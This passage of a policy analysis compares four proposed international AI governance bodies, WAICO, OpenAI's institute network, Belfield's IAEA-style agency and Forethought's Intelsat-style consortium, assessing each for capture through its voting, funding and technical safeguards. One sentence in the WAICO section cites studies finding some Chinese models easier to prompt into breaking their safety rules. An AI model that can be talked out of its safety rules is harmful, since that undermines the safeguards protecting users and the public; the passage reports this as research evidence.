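WAICO's defenders point to its membership. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called WAICO an answer to the Global South, and that António Guterres said at the launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Any state may apply to join, and a member can leave after a year's notice. Blablová adds that Washington's abrupt policy changes on foreign access to Anthropic's models could make China look like the steadier partner.

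So far there are no grounds for calling WAICO captured. It has made no known decisions that go against its mandate, and most of its members seem to want what China offers. A real test would come if members wanted something that hurt Chinese companies. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to prompt into breaking their safety rules than comparable Western ones. If the Council adopted a safety standard that those models failed, against China's wishes, that would be good evidence of independence.

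### OpenAI's network of institutes

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, suggested a US-led AI governance body in May 2026, as Donald Trump arrived in China for talks with Xi. Lehane said it could resemble the IAEA and include China, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. Governments could build it by linking CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing office, with safety institutes in other countries.

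OpenAI's proposal, published on 21 September, was more modest. The company asked the United States to lead work on technical standards for frontier models, above all for AI systems that take over more of the work of developing their successors. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists the ten countries whose institutes OpenAI wants to involve: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, but not China. The standards would cover how to measure automated research, which research processes need immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents. OpenAI ruled out licences and compulsory review before release, and left each government to decide whether to adopt the standards.

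A network like this needs no common vote, because each government can adopt or ignore the result, so influence comes from drafting it. CAISI would coordinate the drafting, and its staff are American officials who take instructions from the commerce secretary. International civil servants at the UN can cite Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bars them from taking instructions from any government. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user, including any foreign evaluators. If Washington and its partners disagreed about whether an American company's accident counted as serious, the people writing the definition would work for Washington.

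Money would give the other governments some influence. Britain's institute has far more money than CAISI, so British staff might do much of the testing behind the standards. But the British government has already learned that its institute can test American models only while Washington allows it.

OpenAI argues that the United States is well placed to lead because of its access to classified intelligence, its expertise in biological and nuclear defence, and its secure computing facilities (OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*). These are real advantages, but they would also make American findings hard to check, because a foreign institute couldn't repeat a test that depends on secret information about weapons.

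China's place is the least settled part of the proposal. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* calls for cooperation among "democracies and like-minded nations", which is hard to reconcile with Lehane's wish to include China. Fox Business found it unclear whether the Trump administration would accept Chinese participation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, expected cooperation with China to be "a little bit limited".

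OpenAI's main answer to worries about control is that the standards would be voluntary and should not favour particular companies, countries or business models. It compares them to the shared technical standards in aviation and finance. Governments agree on aviation standards in a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, where all members elect a council of 36 states. A state that can't comply with a standard can report the difference. The aviation comparison helps less than it seems to, because OpenAI's proposal includes the freedom to differ but not the elected council.

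This design is still the least open to capture of the four because its standards are voluntary, as long as countries lose little by refusing them. That could change quickly. If the Commerce Department sold advanced chips only to countries that had adopted CAISI's standards, other governments would be in the position of Gruber's reluctant members, who joined because staying out had become worse than joining.

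An assessor should also ask whether companies would steer the agency. OpenAI would have to follow the standards it is proposing, and industry bodies would help to write them. A standard without compulsory review suits the developers. OpenAI says that independent experts and academics should have a say too, but that would not stop an institute from relying on the developers' own measurements when it has no others. The United States may also refuse to lead, since Trump opposes global control of AI, although he might not count a voluntary, American-led network as global control.

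### An IAEA for AI, with control over chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency backed by a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would promote AI research and access to AI, and check that countries regulate their most advanced developers properly. Countries without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips. In Belfield's account, the agency would grow out of the international network of safety institutes and the AI summits, first running evaluations, then agreeing on safeguards, and only later trying out audits and data centre inspections.

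He thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip involve only one to three companies.

If the agency closely copied the IAEA's rules, the United States and China would each have one vote on the board and would be its two largest funders, and its headquarters could be in a neutral city. By these measures, this is the fairest of the four designs, with the United States as the strongest member and China not far behind.

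The chip agreement, however, gives exporting countries a power that an IAEA-style board cannot easily control. Belfield's rule forbids sales to uncertified countries but does not require anyone to sell to certified ones. The United States could therefore accept the agency's certificate for China and still refuse to license the chips, which would remove China's best reason to let inspectors in. Exporters could also make exceptions for friendly countries, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did for India in 2008. The treaty could address both problems by requiring exporters to approve sales to certified members within, say, 90 days unless the board agrees to a refusal, and by letting only the board grant exceptions.

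The threat of losing chips also affects countries unevenly. Because TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips in Taiwan with Dutch machines, Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off an uncertified United States. But Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence and is very unlikely to try. If Huawei's chips improved, China would lose less from a cutoff each year. Countries that buy all their chips and train no frontier models would have the most to fear from losing their certificates.

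Belfield's technical ideas are better protection against capture than the voting rules. Every advanced chip would have a unique number in a register, and inspectors would audit the chain of ownership at random, so neither the staff nor a member's intelligence service would choose the targets. For data centres, he cites a proposal for auditors to send coded challenges to randomly selected chips. A chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, so there would be much less to leak than from a physical inspection. Engineers would have to show that this works on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may want to cheat.

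Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. If governments adopted both ideas, the risk of capture would rise, because the agency's main job would be to check a project led by its strongest member.

Belfield answers that a shared regime would reassure governments and that they can build it in small steps over years or decades. His starting point was the American reporting rules in a 2023 executive order, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Belfield also says the case for his plan would be much weaker if developers found ways to make powerful models with far less computing power.

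Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, who want governments to stop the race to superintelligence, went further in a draft agreement of November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model, and would track AI chips. Either leader could end the cap by withdrawing, whatever votes and seats the other members had. These two strongest members would each have reason to stop the other from steering the coalition, but they could also agree to be lenient with each other, and the others would find that hard to prevent.

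### A consortium on the Intelsat model

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) owned and ran the first global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat as evidence that a dominant state will sometimes share a valuable technology with its allies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

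The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat, the satellite communications organisation, in 1964. Votes depended on expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres as well as international ones, which raised the American figure by including calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. An AI agency's founders would have to make a similar choice about what to count if they tied votes to compute.

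Forethought gives the initial American share of the votes as 60.1% and says it could never fall below 50.5%, because new members could take at most 17% of the total. The initial share was probably closer to 61%, since a proportional cut of 17% would reduce 60.1% to just under half. Either way, the United States could block any decision but could not pass the most important ones alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so with their help the United States could eventually overrule the Europeans on these decisions.

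COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created, cast the American votes and also managed the whole system. Members took most decisions unanimously, but a member that both votes and runs the daily work has more control than its votes alone give it.

The members then agreed to changes that weakened the American position. The 1964 deal required them to negotiate permanent terms, which took effect in 1973 and limited each member state to 40% of the votes. Intelsat's own staff took over the management during the 1970s. By 1996 COMSAT's investment share was 19%, still the largest, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

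Intelsat is therefore a real example of privileges that expired. The United States agreed in advance that they would expire because it expected its technical lead to shrink and wanted quick results while that lead lasted.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), labelled a work in progress, applies the model to AI. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found the project, build AGI together and ban other frontier training. Votes would follow ownership. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would share 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would not get votes.

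With 52%, the United States could take every ordinary decision alone, and the other members' votes would make no difference. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which countries to shut out of AI trade, would need two-thirds of the votes. How much this would restrain the United States depends on who buys the shares and how members count the two-thirds:

| Who owns shares with votes | US share of the votes cast by owners | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
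|---|---|---|
| Founders only, before other sales | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and cooperating countries; companies buy the other 23% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Countries own all the shares | 52% | No |

If members measured the two-thirds against all shares, including those without votes, the United States would always need help. The draft leaves this open.

Forethought's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. With nine founders, the United States would need five allies, and any four could block it. The plain-English treaty text in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The founders' clause is the allies' main protection, so an assessor would want to know which version Forethought intended. The list of major decisions also omits budgets, staff appointments and the timing of training runs, so the United States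 might settle those alone even with the founders' clause.

The plan offsets some of this with technical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding state could shut the data centres down with kill switches. The project would encrypt the models and divide the files, and at least six founders would have to agree to unlock them. These measures guard against an American takeover until a model goes into use. Computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it, so a working copy would then exist on machines in the United States.

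Cost may be a bigger obstacle than the voting rules. Forethought estimates that if current trends continue, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight smaller founders would then have to pay $150 billion for their 15% share, and would still lose every ordinary vote.

Forethought admits that the membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. It argues that Washington would accept nothing less than a majority, and that the likely alternative is American control with no partners. It also argues that allies have more to bargain with than they had in 1964, because the United States now depends on Dutch machines and other countries' chips. The allies could form a coalition first and then negotiate together. Because the founders would openly give the United States its majority, American use of that majority would not count as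 capture, but the charter would be lopsided.

The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on what happens later. Under the draft, the members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. At Intelsat, the American share fell partly because other countries used the satellites more, but the AI consortium would fix the American share at 52% regardless of use. If AGI greatly increased the American lead in those five years, the other founders would have little leverage left to demand better terms. The kill switches could stop the project but could not force the United States to negotiate.

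### Findings and gaps

For the agency on the IAEA pattern, the entries on votes, money and posts assume that the founders copied the IAEA's rules.

| | WAICO | OpenAI's network | Belfield's agency | Forethought's consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest member | China | United States | United States, then China | United States |
| Votes | 1 of 38 if all signatories ratify; 13 block | No common vote | 1 of 35 on the board | 52%: enough for ordinary decisions |
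| Money | Scale of dues not set | Each country funds its own institute | US about 25%, China about 19% | US invests 52% |
| Posts | Chair elected with regard to region | American officials coordinate | Head needs two-thirds of the board | US could appoint alone |
| Seat | Shanghai | US Commerce Department | Open; could be neutral | Half the computing in the US |
| Information | Chinese models, training and systems | American models and secret data | Chip register and random audits | The project holds the models, in divided files |
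| Left to judgement | Who gets Chinese aid | What counts as a serious incident | Which countries may import chips | Which countries may trade in AI |
| Defenders' answer | Open to every state; serves the Global South | Standards are voluntary | Small steps that reassure governments | Better than American control without partners |
| Not yet known | First head of staff; headquarters terms; third ratification | Whether Washington wants it; China's place | Whether exporters must sell to certified states | Which two-thirds rule applies; who would pay |
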